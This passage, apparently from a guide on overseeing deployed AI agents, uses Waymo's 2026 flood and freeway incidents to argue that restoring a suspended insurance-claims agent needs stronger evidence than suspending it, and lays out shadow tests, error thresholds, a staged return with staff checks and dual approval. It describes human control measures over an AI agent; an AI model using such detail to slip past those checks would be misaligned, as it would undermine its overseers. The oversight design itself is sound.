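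Waymo's record in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. In May, less than two weeks after Waymo sent all 3,791 of its cars a software patch for flooded roads, another car drove into standing water. The company then paused service in five cities, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Its cars also returned to California's freeways after construction-zone incidents in the spring. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from freeways again, after three cars entered a closed construction zone and another appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to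 Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so a handful of incidents may still be a low rate. But two dry weeks provide almost no evidence that a software update helps the cars handle flooded roads. The relevant exposure is the number of flooded roads they have encountered since the update.

The insurer should demand more evidence to restore the agent than to suspend it. A supervisor may stop the agent on a 22% suspicion, because a mistaken suspension does little harm. When the agent returns, it has already failed once, and a fix can easily cover the cases people noticed but miss similar ones. If the insurer used one threshold for both decisions, it would also keep suspending and restoring an agent whose error rate was near that threshold.

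In the flight-data example, the first condition is that somebody has found and corrected the cause, for example by adding the airlines' own arrival times. The second is a test on past claims. Suppose reserve staff decided 800 delay claims during a two-week suspension, about 200 of them close to the policy's minimum. The agent can decide the same claims overnight, as in a shadow run, without paying anyone. Nobody should have used these claims to design the fix.

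The insurer might require 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 4% on all delay claims and below 6% on the borderline ones. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that allows at most 22 mistakes in 800 claims and at most six in the 200 borderline claims. An agent that is back to a 2% error rate would pass the first test 94% of the time and the second 89% of the time. An agent with a 6% error rate on all delay claims would almost never pass the first test.

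| Stage | Delay claims the agent decides | Checks by staff | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past claims | None | All 800 decisions | At most 22 mistakes, and at most 6 in the 200 borderline claims |
| First week back | 40, chosen at random | All 40, before payment | At most 2 mistakes |
| Second week | 200, chosen at random | 100 | At most 4 mistakes |
| Next four weeks | All 400 | 50 a week | Fewer than 4 mistakes in every week |

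An agent that gets 2% of claims wrong would have about a 95% chance of passing each of the first two weeks. One that still gets 10% wrong would have a 22% chance of passing the first week and a 2% chance of passing the second.

Those two weeks cost about $5,600 in staff time, while a failed fix would cost $20,000 a week. If a fault would take a week to notice, the gradual return is worth its cost only when the chance that the fix has failed is above 28%. If it would take two weeks, the threshold is 14%. If the fix works well on past claims, the insurer might reasonably think the risk is lower than that and skip a stage. The insurer should be more patient when the problem was a new kind of forgery, because it can't learn from old claims how forgers will respond to the fix.

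The daily limits that applied before the suspension should also cover the backlog, so that the returning agent doesn't decide 600 waiting claims overnight.

One supervisor can stop the agent, but the head of claims and the manager of the flight-data contract should both have to approve its return. If the agent fails a second time for the same reason, the insurer should remove delay claims from the operating envelope and treat any later return as a new application, starting with the tests on simulated changes.
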